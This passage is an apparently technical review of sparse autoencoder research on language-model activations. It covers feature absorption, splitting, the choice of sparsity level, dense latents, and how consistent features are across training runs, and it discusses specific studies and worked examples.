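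Part of the decline may occur because the score is averaged over all the old latents. 64 new latents amount to half of a 128-latent dictionary but only 0.1% of a 65,536-latent one. If each new latent affects only a few related old ones, the average will fall as the dictionary grows, even if those few change just as much. The random baseline is also lenient because new latents and training changes, unlike random directions, both tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most, so a small positive score is not proof of hedging.

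In one case, a latent added to an 8,192-latent SAE came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Because "rel" is also used for links to other kinds of file, the old latent looks like a parent that had partly included the style-sheet feature and lost that part to the new latent.

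Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption causes hedging instead, as happens in the small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each of five nested dictionaries 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores over both plain SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs, but spurious correlation removal worked better with higher inner weights. They doubt that one weight can balance the errors for every feature.

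### Too many latents: combinations

An SAE with extra latents can use them to lower the sparsity penalty on its codes. In the earlier example of two features along the axes of a plane, a dictionary with two latents could contain either the axes or the diagonals. With three latents, it can contain both axes and the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$.

| Input | L1 with two axis latents | L1 with the diagonal added |
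|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1.414 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the larger one has the lower loss no matter how rare the joint inputs are. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce this code. For an input $(x,y)$, the three latents compute $x-y$, $y-x$ and $\sqrt2(x+y-1)$, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. At $(1,1)$, only the diagonal latent is active.

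Demian Till's argument about combinations in the 2024 forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* applies to any SAE with enough latents. The number of possible combinations is practically unlimited, since 1,000 features already form 499,500 pairs.

A growing dictionary should add mostly new features at first and more and more combinations later. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that L1 causes, adding a latent for a missing feature of strength 1 that fires on a share $p$ of inputs lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Adding a diagonal latent for two known features that occur together on a share $q$ of inputs lowers it by $0.586\lambda q$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the combination lowers the loss more once it is about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Two independent features that each fire on 5% of inputs coincide on 0.25%, so a latent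 for their combination lowers the loss more than one for any missing feature rarer than about one input in 6,000.

Dorrell worked out where this process ends if the number of latents is unlimited. With enough latents, the best dictionary has one latent for each ray (a half-line starting at the decoder's bias) that contains data, and each input activates a single latent. This is because one latent can reconstruct every point on a ray by activating more or less strongly, and no exact code for those points has a lower L1 penalty.

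Dorrell also gives a test for whether adding a latent to an optimal dictionary of a given size could lower the loss. This version of the loss penalizes each unit of activation by $2\lambda$, and a new latent helps only if the reconstruction error on some input is longer than $\lambda$. In the plane, the penalty shrinks the axis latent at $(1,0)$ from 1 to $1-\lambda$, which leaves an error of length $\lambda$, so a new latent would not help there. At $(1,1)$ both axis latents shrink, the error $\lambda(1,1)$ has length $1.41\lambda$, and adding a diagonal latent lowers the loss. Splitting stops once no input has an error longer than $\lambda$. On cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

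Few activations in a language model are likely to lie on exactly the same ray, so in the limit the dictionary would have close to one latent per token. Gao and colleagues described such a dictionary as revealing no structure. Practical SAEs have far fewer latents, so the limit shows which way the L1 penalty pushes a dictionary but not how far a real one has moved in that direction.

Splitting a feature across more latents can lower the loss even when the latents have random directions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with two round clouds of points. Their centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 2 from it, and the points scatter around them with standard deviation 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The clouds are far enough apart to tell which one a point came from more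 than 95% of the time, yet 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best two.

The result is due to the high dimension. The scatter adds up over 100 dimensions, so a typical point lies about 10 from the origin, but its component along the direction of its own cloud averages only 2. The best match among 1,000 random directions has a component of a little over 3, so the random dictionary usually contains a latent that fits the point better than the true latent does. This better fit comes from matching noise that has no sparse description, so the example is most relevant to layers with a lot of dense variation.

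Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. According to Shi and colleagues, at least ten latents shared a single two-valued attribute of word position, and each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Shi and colleagues know of no study that has established whether those latents have different causal roles.

### Curved features

Some features may not be single directions. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle in the activations. An SAE can represent the circle with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each fire on a short arc. In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the loss of ReLU SAEs trained on points from a circle kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose into the dozens. If extra latents keep reducing the loss on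 common curved features in this way, a larger dictionary may use its new latents for those features and miss rarer ones.

They analyse this as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ fires with probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. An SAE with $N$ latents in total should then choose the $n_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

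At the optimum, adding a latent would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature, which makes $n_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta>\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. Even one curved feature can limit how many features the SAE finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

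Nobody knows either exponent for a real model. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency falls with rank $i$ roughly as $i^{-0.74}$ in one and $i^{-0.57}$ in the other. They infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, which would put the SAEs outside the harmful regime. Splitting and absorption also distort the frequencies, as they acknowledge, so the measurement is weak evidence either way.

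They regard a different result as the best reason for optimism. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, SAEs kept improving slowly up to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis.

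In Dorrell's limit, tiling would continue endlessly both on a hollow circle and when the distance from the center varies, because every direction is still a separate ray. The encoder probably explains the difference between the two cases. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, which can cut off a short arc of a hollow circle but cannot isolate a narrow range of angles at every distance once the distance varies. An SAE's simple encoder may therefore prevent some of the splitting that would lower its loss.

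Evidence from real models is mixed on whether tiling occurs. Tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few of these in Gemma Scope. In the SAE they examined closely, the most nearly identical pairs each included a latent that never fired. However, Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B. Explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents to describe a curved feature, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the feature occupies. This suggests that many latents cover the same feature redundantly.

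### Evidence that features persist

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues makes the more hopeful prediction that larger dictionaries will keep the common features and add rarer ones. They tested it on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. Using 90 million texts, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

Directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents were matched one to one with those in each larger SAE, and a match required a cosine of at least 0.7. In the Gemini model, 72.6% of the directions had a match in every larger SAE, and in the Nemotron model 69.4% did. Common features were more likely to persist. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, with a longer tail of narrow ones. This differs from ordinary clustering, where clusters shrink as their number grows.

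These results fit well with the novel latents in GPT-2, because the theory implies that a larger dictionary contains both old and new features. But a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for persistence. A fully absorbed child latent, with direction $(a+c)/\sqrt2$, has a cosine of 0.707 with the parent's direction $a$, so it would count as a match even though it fires only on the child. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activations, which is a better check for splitting. Most of the result holds by that measure, with 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisting.

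They then tested whether general and specific concepts can have latents in the same dictionary. For three labelled hierarchies (the first letters of words, places, and biological species), they chose the best latent for each concept and measured its F1 score on held-out examples. Average scores at every level of the hierarchies were highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Latents for some parent concepts disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries and came back in the largest. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

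| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing cases. Their directions still contained some of the general "a" direction.

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with three related features, pet, dog and cat. A dictionary with only one latent learns mostly "pet", with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With three, it can learn all the features separately. They call the mixtures molecules, and the one-latent case is the same as hedging. In one example, a 4,096-latent SAE had a single latent for several things connected with the word "transform", including the film franchise,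 electrical transformers and mathematical operations. The largest SAE had separate latents for these.

The number of active latents also increased with dictionary size, which complicates this account. The 512-latent and 2,048-latent SAEs both used 32, so the parent disappeared when only size increased. But the 131,072-latent SAE, where the parent returned, used four times as many. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip vanished. They suggest that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. If so, increasing dictionary size does harm mostly when this limit is too strict.

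### Why the theories disagree

The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents, including a chain from "Music" through "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". In Dorrell's analysis, strictly nested latents like these cannot coexist in an optimal dictionary, and extra latents represent increasingly fine combinations.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each theory penalizes. Dorrell's loss penalizes every unit of activation. On an input with two features, a diagonal latent always reduces total activation by 0.586 units, so there is always an incentive to add one. A TopK SAE can use up to $k$ latents per input without penalty. If $k$ is at least the number of features present, two axis latents already reconstruct $(1,1)$ perfectly, and a diagonal latent doesn't improve the reconstruction. If $k$ is too small, replacing two axis latents with one diagonal latent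 allows another latent to be active, and the incentive returns. This would explain why the dip vanished when the smaller SAEs had more active latents.

The theorems of Peng and colleagues assume an isometry condition that excludes the diagonal latent, just as it excluded the combined direction for tree and sidewalk. SAE training does not enforce this condition, so the theorems do not settle whether a TopK SAE will avoid combinations.

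The experiments don't show which theory is right either, because they differ in too many ways. Leask and colleagues found apparent combinations in L1 SAEs trained on individual tokens in GPT-2, while Peng and colleagues found persistent features in TopK SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts. The penalty, the model or the type of activation could explain the difference.

Researchers could run a better test by training L1 and TopK SAEs on the same layer of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as a next step for their own predictions. They would need several training runs for every combination of dictionary size and L0, so that the two vary separately. The text should include features that vary independently, such as language and subject, with equal amounts of French law, French cookery, English law and English cookery. Researchers could then count the latents that fire only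 on a combination such as French law, and check whether the general latents for French and for law still fire on it.

If the L1 penalty causes SAEs to combine features, larger L1 SAEs should have more latents for combinations such as legal text in French, while TopK SAEs with enough active latents should keep language and subject separate. If the number of combined latents grows with size in both types of SAE, the atomic theory's prediction fails for that layer. The researchers would also have to check that the activations for French legal text are close to the sum of the separate contributions of French and law. Otherwise the network may have its own feature for the combination, and a latent for it would be correct.

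A version of this experiment that needs less compute would start from a trained SAE that already has separate latents for two features, add the diagonal latent by hand and continue training. Under an L1 penalty, the new latent should persist and activate in place of the two original latents when both features are present. In a TopK SAE with enough active latents, it should have no advantage over the original two.

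## How the sparsity level changes the features

Peng and colleagues found that general latents missing from medium-sized dictionaries returned when more latents could be active at once. Most studies nevertheless treat the number of active latents, L0, as a free choice. They compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and prefer the design with the lowest error at each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained at any other value mixes features together.

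### Too few active latents

Their smallest test uses synthetic activations built from five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active per input. They call this average the true L0. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction, but none of each other's. The amount they took on was negative when their features' correlation with the first feature was −0.4, and zero when there was no correlation. Lowering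 L0 further made the mixing worse, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

Most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together, so negative mixing could be widespread. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A short calculation shows why the sign of the mixing follows the correlation. Suppose feature $j$ is sometimes active when its latent is not, because the limit on active latents excludes it. Now tilt the direction of another latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. If the codes stay fixed and the decoder's bias already has its best value, the average squared error changes by about

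$$-2\varepsilon\,\operatorname{Cov}(z_i, r_j),$$

where $z_i$ is latent $i$'s activation and $r_j$ is the amount of feature $j$ missing from the reconstruction. If latent $i$ tends to be active when some of feature $j$ is missing, a positive tilt lowers the error. If it tends to be inactive then, a negative tilt does. If the two are unrelated, no small tilt helps, because the bias already supplies the average missing amount.

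Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a related theorem for a TopK SAE that has no biases and uses the decoder's transpose as its encoder. If latent $i$ fires on some share of inputs where feature $j$ is active but excluded, tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ lowers the error on those inputs by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, and training moves away from it wherever it starts.

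The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It requires only that the features sometimes occur together, so it predicts mixing even between independent features. Because feature strengths are positive, it also always predicts a positive tilt, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the direction reverses for anti-correlated features. The mismatch is probably because the trained SAEs had a decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out.

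A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at the true L0 again recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, especially those for the most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE from the 50 true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. It had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0.

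Part of this gap may come from biases, because the trained SAE could use its bias to supply the average contribution of the features it left out, while the correct SAE had no bias. But the five-feature SAE, which started from the correct directions and was free to adjust its bias, still moved away from those directions, so the loss does favour mixed latents when L0 is too low.

When L0 was set below its true value, the trained SAEs had lower errors than the correct SAE. A researcher who relied on the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject a method that recovered the features perfectly.

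### Too many active latents

At an L0 of 18, the 50-feature SAE still learned many correct latents, but others became mixtures, this time for a different reason. An SAE with more active latents than it needs can represent the same activation in several ways, as in the two-point example, where the rotated dictionary worked as well as the correct one once both latents could fire. The correct dictionary is still among the best solutions, but other dictionaries can reach the same loss.

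Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether SAEs could recover from a poorly chosen starting L0. They moved L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 training steps and kept it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

The results suggest that a low L0 pushes latents into a local minimum, where they stay even after the limit is loosened, and that a high L0 does not. However, the final stage lasted only 5,000 steps, so the latents may recover with longer training. Either way, it is safer to start with too many active latents and reduce the number.

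### Estimating the right level from the decoder

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that doesn't require it. Mean pairwise decoder similarity is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|,$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. If two latents for orthogonal features each take on some of a third feature, their directions move closer together. With a component of 0.3 along the third feature in each, for example, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.09.

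In the 50-feature model, the measure was lowest at the true L0, even though the loss did not penalize angles or correlations. This supports the first view, that the right amount of sparsity can separate correlated features without a decorrelation penalty. However, the features in this model were orthogonal by construction, so low similarity was a good sign. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, forcing them to overlap, the minimum was only roughly at the true L0.

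They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, decoder similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The same region gave the best results on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can recognise labelled concepts from a few latents.

The curves differed above 200. Llama's had a clear minimum, while Gemma's was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, and suggest combining it with probing where labels exist. It may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled tests are scarce.

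Low similarity between feature directions also doesn't show by itself that the features are correct. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that correlated contexts in language-model activations lead to dictionaries whose directions have high cosine similarity. If the network's own features overlap, the L0 with the lowest similarity may not be the one that recovers them.

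The agreement with probing therefore matters, but the peak is only a rough estimate. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, and found most of them noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed. Chanin advises against using two of them at all, including spurious correlation removal, which Jin and colleagues used to compare decorrelation penalties.

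For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250. Most of the L0 values they could find for public SAEs were below 100, including those for larger models. Korznikov and colleagues tested OrtSAE on this layer at an L0 of 70, and Jin and colleagues compared their methods on it at 100. If the estimate is right, the penalties in those comparisons may have been correcting problems caused by a low L0. Repeating the comparisons at an L0 of 200 or more would show how much the penalties still help.

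### Whether training can find the level itself

In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights. This makes sense if features are either absent or clearly present. Activating a latent for a feature of strength $m$ lowers the squared error by $m^2$ if the feature is present and doesn't lower it otherwise, so any penalty per active latent between zero and $m^2$ leads to the same number of active latents.

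Language models may have many weak features, for which there is no such gap. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs had their lowest decoder similarity at an L0 of about 250 to 300, compared with about 200 for BatchTopK. The JumpReLU SAEs also did much better than BatchTopK on sparse probing when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, whereas a trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all of them.

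Training with a sparsity penalty does not always produce codes as sparse as the true ones, even on synthetic data. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on data with known, partly nested features. None recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones, and the median cosine similarity between a latent and its closest true feature was 0.5 to 0.7. The runs covered 10 of 165 planned combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, so other settings may work better.

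### Features that are not sparse

Some latents are active on a large share of tokens at any ordinary L0. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether dense latents, defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, come from the training procedure or from the network.

Researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. When they removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The dense latents therefore depend on a particular part of the activations rather than on noise in training.

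Some dense latents in Gemma-2-2B track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish meaningful words from grammatical ones, or promote next tokens that start with a particular letter. One pair tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, and removing it makes those predictions more confident.

Other dense latents seem to change their meaning from text to text. In one text, one of two latents with opposite directions responded to facts about a casino and the other to the search for a buyer. In another text, they responded to healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such directions and had a language model judge which of the two topics the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 53–80%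 when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent may mark whichever topic is current rather than a single concept.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may span the right subspace without matching the features in it, because latents that fire so often are under little pressure from sparsity to line up with one feature each.

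Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, at least partly because of the SAE's design. Latents in most SAEs cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this splits natural axes such as positive and negative sentiment, and proposes selecting latents by absolute value so that one latent can cover both directions. Dorrell notes that the opposite pairs disappear in SAEs that do this.

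Dorrell also derived when an L1 penalty causes the split. Suppose the data are a single number $x$ that varies across inputs. The reconstruction starts at the decoder's bias $b$, and one latent can move it up while another can move it down. When reconstruction is almost perfect, the L1 penalty is the average distance $|x-b|$, which is lowest when $b$ is the median of $x$.

If $x$ is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median is that minimum and one latent is enough. If $x$ is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the median usually lies between the extremes, so the best solution uses one latent for values above the median and another for values below it. Using more than two latents would not lower the loss.

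For example, let $x$ be 0 on 40% of inputs and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. With the bias at 0, a single latent has an average L1 cost of 0.300 and fires on 60% of inputs. Moving the bias to the median of $x$, about 0.167, and adding a second latent in the opposite direction lowers the cost to 0.283, and each latent then fires on half of the inputs. The exception is a variable that is only ever on or off. If it is on 60% of the time, the bias moves to the "on" value and a single latent fires when it is off.

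Neither latent in such a pair can fire on more than half of the inputs, which agrees with the 10% to 50% range that Sun and colleagues describe. But they found the pairs in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents instead of the total activation. The incentive to form pairs is probably different in these SAEs. With the bias in the middle of the data, the SAE can leave both latents off for values near the bias and add little error.

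The dense signal therefore seems to come from the network, while the SAE splits it into two latents. Changing L0 is unlikely to remove the signal, since Sun and colleagues found latents aligned with the activations' main direction of variation on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at every L0 and dictionary size they tried.

### What a correct L0 presupposes

According to the forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the data. Synthetic data has a true L0 because the experimenter decides which features are active, but a language model has one only if each of its activations contains a definite number of features.

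Dense signals make such a count difficult. Every token has a position in its sentence, so a feature for position would always be active. Whether it counts as one feature or two depends on where the zero point lies. Weak features raise a similar problem, since the count depends on how strong a feature must be to qualify as present.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also gives preliminary evidence against treating an activation as a simple collection of features. It made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and found that changes in the set of active latents did not match them well. Badly trained latents could produce the same mismatch even if the network did combine separate features.

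Even when the data has a true number of active features, the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the data with 50 features. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average, although hedging still mixed in some of the other features. The value of about 200 for Gemma and Llama therefore applies to dictionaries of 32,768 latents, and a larger dictionary would probably need a higher L0.

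No single number of active latents is right for every input. BatchTopK lets the number vary, but *Size Doesn't Matter* points out that this variation doesn't always reflect content. A token whose activation has a large norm gets higher scores on all latents at once, so it takes a larger share of the batch's quota. *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead estimates each text's complexity with a linear probe and allows more active latents for complex texts. This assumes that texts the probe rates as more complex contain more features.

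Different latents may also need different sparsity levels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly ordinary activations project onto the decoder directions of their Gemma SAEs. They expected latents that mix features to give a wider spread around zero. The spread was narrower at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate group of very large projections appeared at 750. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

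Finally, the right L0 may not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues concluded from their first-letter experiments that changing an SAE's sparsity or size was not enough to solve it. In the synthetic test where they found absorption without an L1 penalty, the limit of two active latents was close to the true L0, which the frequencies of the 12 features imply is between 1.9 and 2.3. At exactly the true L0, absorption would no longer free a latent needed for another feature. But the absorbed dictionary would still reconstruct the data as well as the faithful one, so training would not favor either one.

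## Which features survive a change of seed, data or method

If latents describe the network, they should reappear when a researcher changes something unrelated to it, such as the random seed used to train them, the sample of text, or the method of analysis. Latents that appear in one run but not the next may be accidents of training.

Runs may agree because they share a network or because they share a loss function, so a feature that reappears across runs may still be a product of the training method. In the parent-and-child example, the absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 loss than the faithful one, so every run that trains well should absorb the parent in the same way.

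### Two runs on the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, and changed only the random initial weights. Because latents have no fixed order, they matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

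The two runs shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, still had accurate explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words.

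Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between SAEs fell when they increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with training time. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This fits the 94% match rate that Leask and colleagues found between two L1 SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

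Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers can achieve high agreement by choosing the right design and settings, and that they should report it routinely. For two dictionaries with $m$ latents each, they measure it as

$$\frac1m\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\sigma(i)})\big| ,$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. On layer 8 of Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents scored 0.80. Random directions in the same space would score at most about 0.15.

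The average hides a large difference between rare and common latents:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The score of 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each SAE design and kept the one with the highest agreement. Their dictionaries were also half the size of the Pythia dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs agreed most in Song and colleagues' study, while L1 SAEs agreed most in Paulo and Belrose's. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs almost never fired, which lowered their average agreement.

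Matching directions across runs is also not enough if the latents fire on different inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that codes often differ between runs even when the dictionaries look fairly stable. Its definition of identifiability requires independent runs to give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes.

### Why runs disagree

A network may have more rare features than a dictionary has room for, so each run could learn a different selection of them. Peng and colleagues use this to reconcile their atomic theory with the seed results. Their recovery principle guarantees recovery of only the most common features, so two good dictionaries may differ in the rest. It also allows the shared fraction to fall as dictionaries grow, as long as the number of shared latents does not. The frequencies reported by Song and colleagues fit this account. But Paulo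 and Belrose also found orphans that fired more often than many of the latents common to all their runs, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation.

In their larger experiment, with nine seeds, about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be unmatched. Many latents therefore have very little chance of reappearing. If they are true features, each run must be selecting them from a pool many times larger than the number it has room for.

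Poor optimisation may also cause the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local minima in the SAE loss. More training increased agreement in their experiments, and Song and colleagues found that agreement between BatchTopK SAEs was still rising after 250,000 steps.

Changing the encoder may also make features more consistent across seeds. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examines the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions, which measures how strongly the latent responds to the direction it writes. In ordinary SAEs, this value is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others, which barely detect the direction they add. Aligned training fixes it at 1 for every latent. (Muchane and colleagues' bi-orthogonality term acts on the inner products between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction.) On layer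 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and 20 active per input, SAEs with aligned training agreed more across seeds throughout training.

This gain could have at least two sources besides better features. The main experiments used 50 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs, so a method that only learns faster would look more stable. Aligned training also nearly eliminates dead latents, which made up about 20% of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. The data no longer constrain a dead latent's direction, so reviving dead latents could raise average agreement even if the other latents stayed the same.

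Stability claims also depend on whether the runs had different starting points. Brzozowski and Chung report that the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to points in the data, comes from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may have helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers.

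Finally, several dictionaries may describe the activations equally well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 features. The dictionaries scored 0.95 for similarity to the true features but only 0.77 for similarity to each other. Song and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that several latents can match the same feature about equally well, so each run may keep different ones. But the first score covers only the 80 best-matching latents, while the second covers all 160. If those 80 had a similarity of 0.95 across runs, the other 80 would average about 0.59 to give the overall 0.77. The gap could therefore come from spare latents that correspond to no single feature.

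Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for signs of equally good dictionaries in a real model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per input. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, which is consistent with the calculation above.

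The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable latents' explanations were more often about spelling, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to reconstruction and the model's predictions.

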